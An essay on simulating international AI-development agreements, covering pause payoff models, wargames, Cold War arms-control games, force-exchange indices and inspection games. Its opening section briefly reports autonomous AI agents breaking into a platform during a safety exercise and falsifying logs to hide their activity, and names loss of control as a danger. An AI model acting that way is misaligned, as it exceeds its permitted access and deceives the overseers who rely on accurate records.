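# Simulating AI risk scenarios for international safety agreements: methods, limits and lessons from arms control

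## What does it mean to simulate an international agreement?

A simulation of an international agreement imitates a treaty and the governments that would be bound by it. Researchers or officials run it to see what follows from stated assumptions. People may play the governments, equations or software may represent them, or inspectors may test real instruments at a real site. Armed forces and diplomats have used such methods for decades. More recently, researchers have applied them to a kind of agreement that does not yet exist, in which rival states would limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence.

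The limits would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers produce such a system in a training run, a long computation in which the system learns from very large amounts of data. The biggest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months. Compute usually means the chips, data centres and electricity needed for this. It matters to treaty drafters because, unlike ideas, it is physical, so inspectors can count chips and visit data centres.

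In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name two dangers that might lead even rival powers to cooperate. The first is misuse, since a capable system could help a terrorist group build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot bring it back under control. In a limited case in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Another worry is war between rivals, because an autonomous system could set off a crisis that neither government intended. The possible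 severity of these dangers is disputed, and Baker and colleagues themselves describe the comparison with nuclear war as debated.

The question is timely in late 2026 because in September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower frontier development. Neither government has accepted a limit. President Trump told a summit in November that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). By December, the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear (The Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To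 Slow Down*).

### The parts of an agreement

A security agreement can be divided into a limit, a declaration, verification, a possible breakout and the response to it. A simulation may cover only one or two of these.

The limit states what the parties may not do. Ideally, an AI treaty would forbid dangerous systems and permit safe ones, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write that rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore uses a proxy, a threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model. A threshold is easy to include in a simulation, but it may be the wrong rule. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a technical limit and showing that the limit addresses the danger are separate tasks. Full compliance in a simulation therefore does not show that the limit makes anyone safer.

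In a declaration, each party reports what it has and how it is using it, such as which data centres it runs and which models it is training there. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties keep the agreement. Baker and colleagues divide it into two jobs: checking that declared uses of compute are what the state claims, and checking that no large undeclared uses exist, in either known or hidden data centres. Possible tools include security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips or their power use, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical tools. A treaty can also make refusal to cooperate with inspectors a violation in itself, so that other parties can act without waiting for inspectors to find a hidden data centre.

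A breakout is a secret or sudden violation meant to gain an advantage before the others can respond. They might respond by resuming their own development, imposing sanctions, or doing something worse. The outcome depends on the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the moment when the others can no longer answer it. Suppose a violator needs six months to gain a decisive lead, inspectors take four months to notice, and the other side needs three more to restart its own programme. The agreement fails because the response comes a month too late, even though the inspectors detected the breakout before the violator gained its lead.

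Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, has most of these parts. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters. Gan asks what happens if one side cheats.

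### The pause as a prisoner's dilemma

A very small model can show why cheating is tempting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray. Gan applies the same structure to two countries. Each can pause its AI programme or advance it, and each combination of choices gives each country a payoff, a number for how much it values that outcome.

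| | Country B pauses | Country B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Country A pauses** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **Country A advances** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

If country B pauses, country A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. A promise to pause does not change the equilibrium because it does not change the payoffs.

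Verification does alter it, by making the 3.2 uncertain. Suppose A advances in secret while B keeps the pause, and let *p* be the chance that B finds out within the response window. If B finds out, it restarts its own programme and A is left with the race payoff of 1.0. If B does not, A collects 3.2. On average, cheating is then worth

*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

and this equals the 2.5 from honest cooperation when *p* is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32%. A chance of detection well short of certainty is enough to take the profit out of cheating. The calculation needs B's threat to be believable, and here it is, since B gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

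The 32% should be treated with caution because the payoffs behind it depend on the values Gan assigns to national survival and control of the technology, and he says no evidence guides those values. Sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's inputs one at a time to see which of them drive its result, shows how much the payoffs matter. Raising the payoff of an undetected breakout from 3.2 to 10, with the other numbers unchanged, increases the required chance of detection from 32% to 83%. Whether a government values a lead in AI at 3.2 or 10 on this scale is almost all that divides people who expect a pause to hold from people who don't, and the model has to take the answer as an input.

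At a 32% chance of detection, a cheater still goes undetected 68% of the time. That is tolerable if the aim is to make cheating unprofitable on average, but less so for a government that regards one successful breakout as a disaster. Verification also makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, because mutual advance remains an equilibrium even with inspectors in place. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating too. Verification also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the pause. Gan goes on to work out how long a pause can last on those terms as compute keeps growing.

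### The methods

The payoff table above is a formal model, a set of equations or rules used to derive outcomes from stated inputs. Formal models are one of several ways to imitate an agreement.

| Method | What goes in | Who or what decides the outcome | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop exercise | A prepared crisis, and people who hold or play the relevant posts | The organisers' script, with a facilitator leading the discussion | Gaps in plans, confusion over who may decide what |
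| Wargame | A starting situation, and players with goals for each side | The players' choices, plus a procedure for working out their effects | A record of moves and of the reasons for them |
| Written scenario | An author's assumptions about technology and politics | The author | One step-by-step account of a possible future |
| Formal model | Payoffs, probabilities, costs | Mathematics | A threshold, or a condition under which parties comply |
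| Computer simulation | Many linked equations or rules, and data to fill them | Software | Paths over time, often a range of them |
| Field trial | Real equipment, sites and inspectors | What the equipment records and the inspectors find | Error rates, delays, costs, ways to cheat |

Tabletop exercises and wargames both gather participants in a room, and people often confuse the two. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a practitioners' guide from NATO Allied Command Transformation that does not have the standing of an official NATO publication, distinguishes them by how freely the players can make decisions. Organisers of an exercise generally want to see how well participants follow their plans and procedures. In a wargame, players make their own decisions against some form of resistance, such as an opponent, a shortage or a negotiation, and then deal with the consequences. If a program makes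 the decisions instead of people, the handbook classes the event as computer-assisted analysis, not a wargame.

Someone must also work out the consequences. This step is called adjudication, and the handbook describes four ways to do it. If a player hides 5,000 chips from the inspectors, an expert can rule on whether the inspectors find them, or the players can argue until they agree on a likely result. The organisers can also use a model to estimate the chance of detection, or apply a rule fixed in advance. In every case the answer comes from whoever set up the adjudication, not from the player who hid the chips. A wargame therefore gives much weaker support for "the inspectors caught the cheater" than for "the player decided to cheat, and gave this reason". The Naval Postgraduate School, which trains US officers in wargaming, notes that a seminar game's rules may be imprecise and leave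 the umpire to apply common sense.

Choosing a model involves a trade-off between clarity and detail. In *Gaming*, a RAND paper on the use of games in forecasting, Brewer (1974) described analytic models such as the prisoner's dilemma as having few variables but offering a lot of insight, and as usually too narrow to solve an actual problem directly. A computer simulation can include far more detail, such as dozens of countries over several decades, but Brewer thought it required an enormous amount of data and that its logic was extremely hard to follow afterwards. He viewed free-form games, in which teams and a referee group work through a scenario with few fixed rules, more favorably. They were cheap and produced the most new ideas, though they were also the hardest to control technically.

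Field trials differ from all of these because they use part of the real system. A trial of inspection equipment needs the actual equipment, whereas a wargame, under Peter Perla's 1990 definition, quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, excludes the activities of actual military forces. Most of this work has yet to be done for AI. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which a team deliberately tries to defeat the safeguards, because they expect that cheats could get around the chip-based methods until engineers make substantial progress.

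### Forecasting, comparing terms, rehearsing

People run these simulations for different purposes, and a result that is good for one purpose can be worthless for another. Some want to forecast what will happen, such as whether and when a particular government will cheat. Others have the narrower aim of comparing treaty terms. They might test whether a lower compute threshold or a faster inspection does more to discourage cheating, with everything else held the same. Simulations are also used as rehearsals, in which the people who would have to carry out an agreement practise an inspection or an emergency call before a real one.

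Forecasts, comparisons of terms and rehearsals each need a different test. A forecast needs validation, which means checking it against events that its makers did not use to build it. A comparison of terms can still be useful with some error in the absolute numbers, as long as the ranking stays the same when the assumptions change. A rehearsal succeeds if it exposes a fault that somebody then fixes, even if the scripted crisis never happens. Fifty years ago, Brewer similarly argued that the standard for judging a game depends on its purpose, and complained that people rarely connect the two in practice.

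Forecasting has always been the weakest claim made for games. Brewer used a classification by the economist Martin Shubik that lists forecasting as only one of eight applications under one of six general purposes. Brewer's explanation was that games suit planners, who want to know the range of things that might go wrong, better than forecasters, who want the single most likely outcome. The NATO handbook likewise recommends wargames as a cheap way to practise staff procedures, but warns against using them alone to predict likely outcomes, partly because no two games with human players run alike. A less respectable use of games is to support a position that an institution already holds, and Brewer cites the games at Japan's Total War Research Institute before Pearl Harbor as an example.

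An invented example shows the difference. Officials from two countries meet for a tabletop exercise. In the script, inspectors have found 5,000 undeclared chips in country B, and the treaty gives country A ten days to demand access to the site. An hour in, A's team discovers that three of its ministries each believe another one has the authority to send the demand. That discovery alone makes the exercise worthwhile as a rehearsal.

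The exercise cannot forecast whether B would cheat, because the organisers wrote the cheating into the script. It is also little help in deciding whether the treaty should set a deadline of two days instead of ten. The organisers could run it again with a two-day deadline and a fresh group, but if the second group did better, the reason might be the deadline or the people. A formal model suits that question because analysts can change only the deadline and work out how much less B would gain from a breakout. But the model would not have revealed the confusion between the ministries, because its equations are based on the assumption that somebody sends the demand.

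## How were games and models used in nuclear arms talks?

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of simulation around real negotiations. The record begins in the mid-1950s at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, several years before Washington and Moscow signed their first bilateral arms control agreement. Role-play came first, followed by game theory and calculations of what would survive a nuclear attack. There is good evidence that games changed how participants thought, patchier evidence that simulations changed the positions governments took into talks, and hardly any that they changed the wording of a treaty.

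### Two rival games at RAND

RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists disagreed about whether anyone could calculate international politics, and each group built a "Cold War Game" to make its case. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history based on RAND's archives, describes both games.

The mathematicians' game ran for two weeks. Players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities, and could trade, form alliances, organise sabotage or go to war. Fixed rules determined the results; the target of a hydrogen bomb attack, for example, could lose half its capital and 30% of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgement to shape the rules but not the play. He thought that if the rules were good enough, one player could follow a proposed US strategy and the outcome would show its consequences. The game did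 not achieve this. In one early game the US and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player for the Middle East then occupied both countries. RAND came to regard the exercise as educational, but not as a source of firm results about how real decision-makers would act.

The social scientists, including Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer, answered with a game with very few rules. Regional specialists played the US, Soviet and Western European governments. They passed their moves in secret to referees, who could reject a move as unreasonable for that country and could leak some of it, accurately or not, to the other side. A separate group called "Nature" added events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader. RAND ran this game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The early games lasted a few days. The final one lasted a month and took up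 almost all the working time of its thirteen participants, including three senior State Department diplomats.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this to the realism of the game, in which players who felt responsible for the consequences became cautious, even if they had argued for bold policies outside it. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, reported that participants judged real foreign policy decisions differently afterwards. His report is decent evidence that the game affected how players thought, although he was a colleague of its designers.

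Any of several differences between the two games might explain why one went nuclear and the other did not, so the contrast proves less than it seems to. The games had different players and different rules, and the mathematicians' players could see each other's boards. The social scientists also told the Soviet and European teams to do what they believed their governments would do, which in 1955 probably ruled out an opening salvo of hydrogen bombs. The mathematicians recorded their play, but RAND no longer has a machine that can read the recordings, so their players' reasons remain unknown.

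The social scientists' game produced one piece of policy analysis that its participants valued. While arguing over the state of NATO, the teams worked out conditions under which the United States could offer its European allies a share in nuclear weapons and the allies could accept. This analysis concerned relations within the alliance, not an agreement with the Soviet Union. Goldhamer had never promised a fast way to test strategies. He wanted slow play because he expected the arguments between players to be the most useful result.

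The format spread quickly. By 1958 the State Department was considering it for training diplomats. Davison took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist and former State Department official, directed a game about the collapse of the Polish government. The political scientist Reid Pauly later studied 26 such games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. Their usual reasons for holding back were deterrence, practicality and reputation, and they seldom called nuclear weapons immoral.

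### The Berlin games of 1961

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard and RAND who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, helped shorten this month-long exercise so that senior officials could finish it in a weekend. He developed the new version in 1960 with Bloomfield and Max Millikan of MIT, and they tried it on an imaginary crisis in the Middle East.

The Berlin crisis soon brought more important players into these games. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that the Western powers leave Berlin, and on 13 August 1961 East Germany began to close the border through the city. Nine days later Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, proposed a game to colleagues at the White House, the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA in *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (1961). His proposed participants included McGeorge Bundy, Henry Kissinger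 and Dean Acheson. Because a leak could have been very damaging, he gave the game a cover name, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

Each side had a team of no more than four people, Red for the Soviet Union and Blue for the United States. In the opening scenario, some military step was imminent or already under way. Both teams then wrote their strategies at the same time. Each strategy had to include the team's next move, what it expected the other side to do, and how it would respond in each case.

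This requirement made the game fast. Suppose Blue writes that it will send a convoy to Berlin, and will switch to an airlift if Red blocks the road. Red writes that it will block the road but will not fire on aircraft. A control team can combine the two papers and play out several days of the crisis without going back to the players. The control team also decided what other countries did, added accidents, and gave each team a different intelligence report. The result became the starting point for the next session. After four sessions in two days, each team read the other's papers, so players could see where they had misread their opponent. Each team then assessed the likely outcome, and everyone met to discuss the game.

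The new format also changed the players' task. RAND's social scientists had asked most teams to imitate their governments. Nitze asked Red and Blue to find the best strategy for their side's objectives, so the game would explore what each side could do instead of what it would do. He told the participants that such a game could neither predict outcomes nor test policies, because it had too many arbitrary elements and a single run could not prove much. Its value lay in practice at reading an enemy's intentions from its actions and at conveying one's own. The Hoover Institution's modern archive entry, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), describes the purpose as testing how America should respond to a crisis in Berlin, which is more than Nitze, who commissioned the game, claimed for it. The entry dates the first game to 8–11 September and a second, at Camp David, to the end of that month. The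 Pentagon later used the same kind of game to study Vietnam, in a series called Sigma.

### Did a game produce the hotline?

The best-known claim about the Berlin games is that they led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Supposedly, the players found that the two governments had no quick way to talk during a crisis, and officials then set out to provide one. The claim is plausible because Schelling was involved in the games and is one of several people credited with the idea of the hotline. But Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, also campaigned for a direct link, and Schelling himself credited a thriller, *Red Alert*, with making governments aware of the need.

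The dates give little support to the claim that the Berlin games led to the hotline. According to Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, the idea of a hotline had already been proposed by 1958, without success. The United States made its formal proposal on 12 December 1962, fifteen months after the first Berlin game but only two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev had sometimes taken many hours to arrive. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the teletype link opened on 30 August. Miller attributes the sudden interest on both sides to their fear during the missile crisis.

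The games may still have prepared some officials to support the hotline when the opportunity came. Proving this would take a document from 1961 or 1962 in which a player cited the game as a reason for wanting the link. Without one, the claim is an anecdote, and the Cuban missile crisis is enough to explain the timing. People probably still repeat the story because it would be such a good example of how games can shape agreements, since a game would have supplied the entire content of the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

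The hotline's creators wanted a channel for clearing up misunderstandings. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, however, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn of a clash between the superpowers, and President Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Officials setting up a channel for AI incidents could also use games to rehearse receiving threats as well as explanations.

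### What an offer gives away

Role-play can show that negotiators misread each other, but it offers no general account of what one side should conclude from the other's proposals. In the mid-1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, to look for one. The firm brought in a remarkable group of game theorists, including Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. (The agency also paid for research on inspection, both as mathematics and in field trials.)

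The talks were hard to model because each side knew things about its own weapons that the other did not, and because the same parties met repeatedly. Harsanyi modelled this ignorance by treating an opponent as one of several possible types, each with a probability. Aumann and Maschler then asked how much a party should use its private knowledge if the other side is watching and the talks will go on for years. Their reports to the agency later became a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

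This example has invented details but the same structure as one of theirs. Country A has two types of missile, X and Y. One is reliable and the other has a serious flaw. A knows which is which, but country B thinks each is equally likely to be the reliable one. Every year, A offers to scrap a batch of one type and keeps a batch of the other. At the same time, B chooses which type to build its defences against. A gains 1 point if it keeps the reliable type and B has prepared for the other, and nothing otherwise. B sees A's offers but gets no other information.

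In the first year, A does best by using what it knows. It keeps the reliable type, B guesses wrongly half the time, and A can expect 0.5 points. But B learns from A's offer which type is reliable and prepares for it from then on, so A gains nothing more. If A instead chooses by tossing a coin, it keeps the reliable type half the time and B guesses wrongly half the time, so A can expect only 0.25 points. However, B learns nothing from a random choice, so A can expect 0.25 points again every year.

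| A's policy | Expected points over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use its knowledge from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin every year | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Toss a coin until the last year, then use its knowledge | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

How B should interpret an offer therefore depends on how long A expects the talks to last. If A expects only one more meeting, its proposal to scrap X is strong evidence that X is the flawed type, but the same proposal may be no evidence of this if A expects ten years of meetings.

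Aumann and Maschler worked out when a side should keep its knowledge secret. Let *p* be the probability that B gives to X being the reliable type. In the example, the most A can secure each year without using its knowledge is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half. Plotted against *p*, this amount forms a single hump, which means that A should reveal nothing in very long talks. In other games the plot has a dip, and if B's belief falls within it, A gains by revealing just enough to shift that belief to one edge or the other. The result applies to contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which describes arms control poorly because both parties want to avoid a war.

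The work had a large influence on economics. Harsanyi and Selten shared the 1994 Nobel memorial prize with John Nash, and Aumann shared the 2005 prize with Schelling. Any influence on the disarmament talks is much harder to find. A negotiator could take from the work the sound advice to ask what an offer reveals, but calculating the answer requires payoffs and probabilities that no delegation had.

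### The cost of striking first

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced their first agreements in 1972, and the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) covered things that governments could count, such as missiles, launchers and warheads. To judge whether one set of counts was safer than another, analysts used force-exchange models, which calculate what one side would have left after an attack on its weapons and how much damage it could then do in return.

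The choice of question matters as much as the arithmetic in these models. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) argued that deterrence was too easy a test. Each side may be deterred in ordinary times but still fear, in a crisis, that the other is about to strike. That fear gives a government a reason to strike first, and its rival knows this. They defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), by Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler, developed the approach into a method for comparing forces.

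One index of the incentive to strike first divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, after absorbing an attack, and multiplies the two ratios. A result near 1 means that neither side gains much by going first, and a result near 0 means that striking second is much worse than striking first.

The numbers below are invented. The example assumes that both countries have identical forces, that two warheads aimed at a missile silo destroy it nine times out of ten, and that neither country can find the other's submarines at sea. The attacker fires first at the silos, then uses its remaining warheads against the rest of the country. The victim retaliates with whatever weapons survive. "Cost" means the share of a country's people and industry that the other side destroys. Kent and Thaler's version also counts the failure to damage the enemy as a cost, which this example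 omits.

| | Every warhead in a silo | Most warheads on submarines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side's forces | 100 silo missiles with 10 warheads each | 30 silo missiles with 10 warheads each, 700 warheads at sea |
| Total warheads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Warheads fired at the silos | 200 | 60 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 100 | 730 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 800 | 940 |
| Cost of striking first | 40% | 88% |
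| Cost of striking second | 90% | 92% |
| Ratio for each side | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Index (ratio × ratio) | 0.20 | 0.91 |

A treaty that capped each side at 1,000 warheads would permit both of these arrangements, although the first is far more dangerous. The index is useful for comparing possible treaty terms, and it can show that a limit on total warheads does not address this difference in danger.

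The ratio is also the probability of attack above which a leader would expect to lose less by striking first than by waiting. In the silo case, a side that strikes first is certain to lose 40%, while a side that waits loses 90% only if the enemy attacks, so the threshold is 40 divided by 90, or 44%. With most warheads on submarines, it rises to 96%. A false alarm that persuades a president that an attack is more likely than not would therefore favour striking first in the silo case and waiting in the submarine case.

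If the attack destroys only half the silos instead of nine in ten, the victim keeps 500 warheads. Suppose these can destroy 80% of the attacker's country. The ratio then rises to 0.89 and the index from 0.20 to 0.79, although neither side has given up a warhead. Accuracy therefore matters a great deal, and the SALT agreements of 1972 did not limit it. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) recounts that Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons while neglecting accuracy, speed, readiness and the number of warheads for each target.

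The index leaves out most of the factors that define a crisis. It does not account for how likely a confrontation is, or how likely each leader thinks an attack is. It also omits leaders who have concluded that war is inevitable, false warnings, breakdowns in command, allies, and other nuclear powers. Although the definition concerns what each side perceives, the calculation starts from weapons, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that leaders see those weapons as the analyst does.

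The nuclear index had physical data to draw on, because decades of nuclear tests had shown what a warhead does to a city or a silo. An equivalent index for an AI agreement would need a figure for the harm a rival could do with a six-month lead, and nobody has measured such harm. That figure would be a guess, like the payoff for an undetected breakout in the pause model discussed earlier.

### From the models to the treaties

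The strongest case that force calculations affected policy concerns missile defence. In the silo example, a defence that can stop 100 warheads makes little difference to a country attacked with 800, but it can stop an entire retaliatory strike of 100. The defence therefore gives the most help to the side that strikes first, because no retaliatory warheads would get through.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that the two superpowers could protect themselves against accidental launches, unauthorised attacks and missiles from third countries without undermining first-strike stability. However, the first phase of the defences that the United States was then planning seemed to go beyond that level of defence.

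In the 1960s Harold Brown, then the Pentagon's head of research, had asked Kent to examine every way of limiting the damage from a nuclear attack, from missile defence to fallout shelters. After most of a year, Kent concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, and at less expense. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, credits this finding with shifting US policy away from limiting damage and towards making sure that enough weapons would survive to retaliate. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences, fits the same reasoning. Kent's calculation therefore plausibly influenced the US position and, through it, a treaty term, though the main evidence for the first step is his own memoir.

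Historians give reasons to be cautious about explaining the nuclear arms talks as a search for stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the Nixon administration negotiated the ABM Treaty with several aims, including both stability and military advantage over the Soviet Union. Cameron goes further, arguing that the search for stability cannot explain the superpower talks. In his account, both governments used arms control to settle the future of Germany, stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons and keep their restless allies in line. Washington also kept improving its weapons, partly to reassure those allies, even where the improvements made a first strike more feasible. Even a perfect model of stability would therefore have covered only some of what the two governments were bargaining over.

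The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, the weapons that lower the index in the silo example. The treaty never entered into force, and the ban's consistency with the model does not prove that the model influenced it.

### A sponsor tests a policy it opposes

In 2009 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, used games to examine the reasoning behind President Obama's nuclear policy. His administration described reductions as a step towards a world without nuclear weapons, and was negotiating New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The foundation opposed the treaty.

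*What Nuclear Gaming Tells Us About New START* (Spring and Brookes, 2010) describes three games run between July and November, each with seven players. The players represented countries resembling the United States, Russia, Israel, Iran and three others in the region. They could acquire nuclear weapons or missile defences, and could negotiate. The games differed mainly in the US player's strategy.

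| US strategy | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Cut its nuclear weapons as an example to others, took forces off alert, and promised to acquire no missile defences for itself or any other player | No other player followed. Some US partners turned to Russia, and a nuclear war broke out that involved the United States |
| Kept a large, modern nuclear arsenal and built no missile defences | An arms race and more nuclear states, but no reported nuclear war |
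| Combined nuclear weapons with missile defences for itself and its allies | Large cuts in offensive weapons, with no arms race and no nuclear war |

Spring and Brookes call the results clear. They conclude that disarmament without missile defence increases instability, and that New START would probably fail to protect the United States, verify existing programmes or prevent proliferation.

Their case has some strength. Cold War models usually had two sides, and by 2009 a US president had to think about Iran and North Korea as well as Russia. A seven-player game can show how a promise that reassures one country alarms another, which Kent and Thaler's index cannot. There is also reason to doubt that other states will disarm because the United States sets an example. Spring and Brookes also objected, on grounds that did not depend on the games, that New START would constrain missile defence,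 do nothing about the Iranian and North Korean programmes, and give Russia time to modernise its forces.

The losing strategy differed from New START. In the first game, the US player made cuts that nobody else had agreed to match and gave up missile defence entirely. The treaty set equal limits for two countries, backed them with inspections, and left the United States with a large arsenal. The strategy's defeat is therefore weak evidence about the treaty. It is even weaker evidence about verification, because the games compared US strategies, not systems of inspection.

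The winning strategy depended on how well missile defence worked, which the game's organisers had to decide. They made the defences imperfect, but a different level of effectiveness might have produced a different winner. Kent and Thaler's calculations show how much the level of defence can matter. A thin defence against a small arsenal, such as a future Iranian one, may be harmless or even calming, while a thick one can make a large nuclear power fear for its ability to retaliate. Heritage's third game and RAND's model could both be right, for different levels of defence and different opponents.

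Each strategy was also played only once, so nobody can separate the effect of US policy from the effect of one aggressive player or one unlucky exchange. Nitze had warned in 1961 that a single run proves little, and RAND had since tried to address this. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes crisis games built for research, with a system for recording the play and a design that let the organisers change a key variable and run the game again.

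A sponsor that already believes in missile defence will naturally write rules in which it works, and may do so in good faith, without noticing that it has made a choice. Heritage could have asked supporters of the treaty to write the US strategy for the first game, and sceptics of missile defence to set its success rate. If the result had stayed the same, the treaty's supporters would have needed to answer it. As it was, the games served mainly as an argument in the ratification debate. The Senate approved New START in December 2010, by 71 votes to 26, without changing the treaty's text.

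## How were inspection rules tested before treaties relied on them?

A treaty that relies on inspection has to settle when inspectors may visit, and it assumes that they will recognise a violation. Mathematicians have studied the timing of visits since the early 1960s. Governments have run practical tests of whether inspectors can recognise a violation, using real bombs, at military bases and beside the Dead Sea.

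### When to visit

If a treaty allows only a few inspections, a country that wants to cheat can plan around them. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) worked out how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or a fixed series of events. Under a ban on nuclear tests, the events might be tremors, any of which could be an earthquake or a hidden explosion.

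The smallest version of this inspection game has two periods, one inspection and at most one violation. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The country scores the opposite. An inspector who visits in the same period as a violation always finds it, and the country can see whether the inspector has come.

| Inspector's score | Country cheats in period 1 | Country waits |
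| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inspector visits in period 1** | +1 | −1 |
| **Inspector waits** | −1 | 0 |

The top-right entry is −1 because the inspector has used up the only visit, so the country can cheat safely in period 2. If both sides wait, the inspector still has a visit for period 2 and the country stays honest.

Let *p* be the chance that the inspector visits in period 1. If the country cheats at once, the inspector's average score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the country waits, the average score is −*p*. The country will pick whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two scores equal. They are equal when *p* is 1/3, which gives an average score of −1/3.

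The same calculation gives the country's strategy. If the country cheats in period 1 with probability *q*, the inspector's average payoff is 2*q* − 1 from visiting and −*q* from waiting, and these are equal when *q* is 1/3. If both sides play this way, the inspector catches a violation in one game out of nine and misses a violation in four. In the other four, the country does not cheat.

The inspector should visit in period 1 only a third of the time, because an unused visit still deters cheating in period 2. A published schedule would be much worse, because the country would cheat in the period without a visit and the inspector would score −1 every time. Tossing a fair coin is better than a published schedule, but the country could wait until period 2, which would hold the inspector to an average of −1/2.

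The inspector also does worse because the country can see whether the visit has been used. If it could not, the inspector could choose a period by coin toss and catch any violation half the time, which would raise the average score from −1/3 to 0. The game can also be used to compare treaty terms. With three periods, the inspector averages −1/2 with one visit and −1/7 with two.

Unpredictability is not always best, though. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an agency, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, dividing its effort between two countries. Suppose that ten inspectors find a violation 80% of the time but five find it only 20% of the time. Sending all ten to a country chosen at random gives a 40% chance of detecting a violation in each country, twice the chance under an even split. But if five inspectors can find a violation 60% of the time,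 the agency should split them evenly, and it can announce the split in advance without lowering the chance of detection.

Later versions of the game added false alarms and missed violations. In *Playing for time*, Avenhaus and Canty (2005) studied inspections in which the speed of detection matters, such as when the other parties have little time to respond. The mathematics seems to have followed treaties more than it shaped them. According to *Inspection games in arms control*, the main challenges for theorists after 1985 came from agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and from apparent failures of nuclear inspection in Iraq and North Korea.

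### Real bombs and fake ones

An American field trial in 1967 showed how far real inspectors fall short of Dresher's, who never overlooks a violation. The trial was part of Project Cloud Gap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran the project from 1963 onward to test whether possible disarmament measures were technically feasible.

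The United States had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Each country would obtain the material by destroying nuclear weapons under inspection. Before either country did so, American officials wanted to know how much Soviet inspectors would learn about American bombs, and whether inspectors could tell real bombs from fakes.

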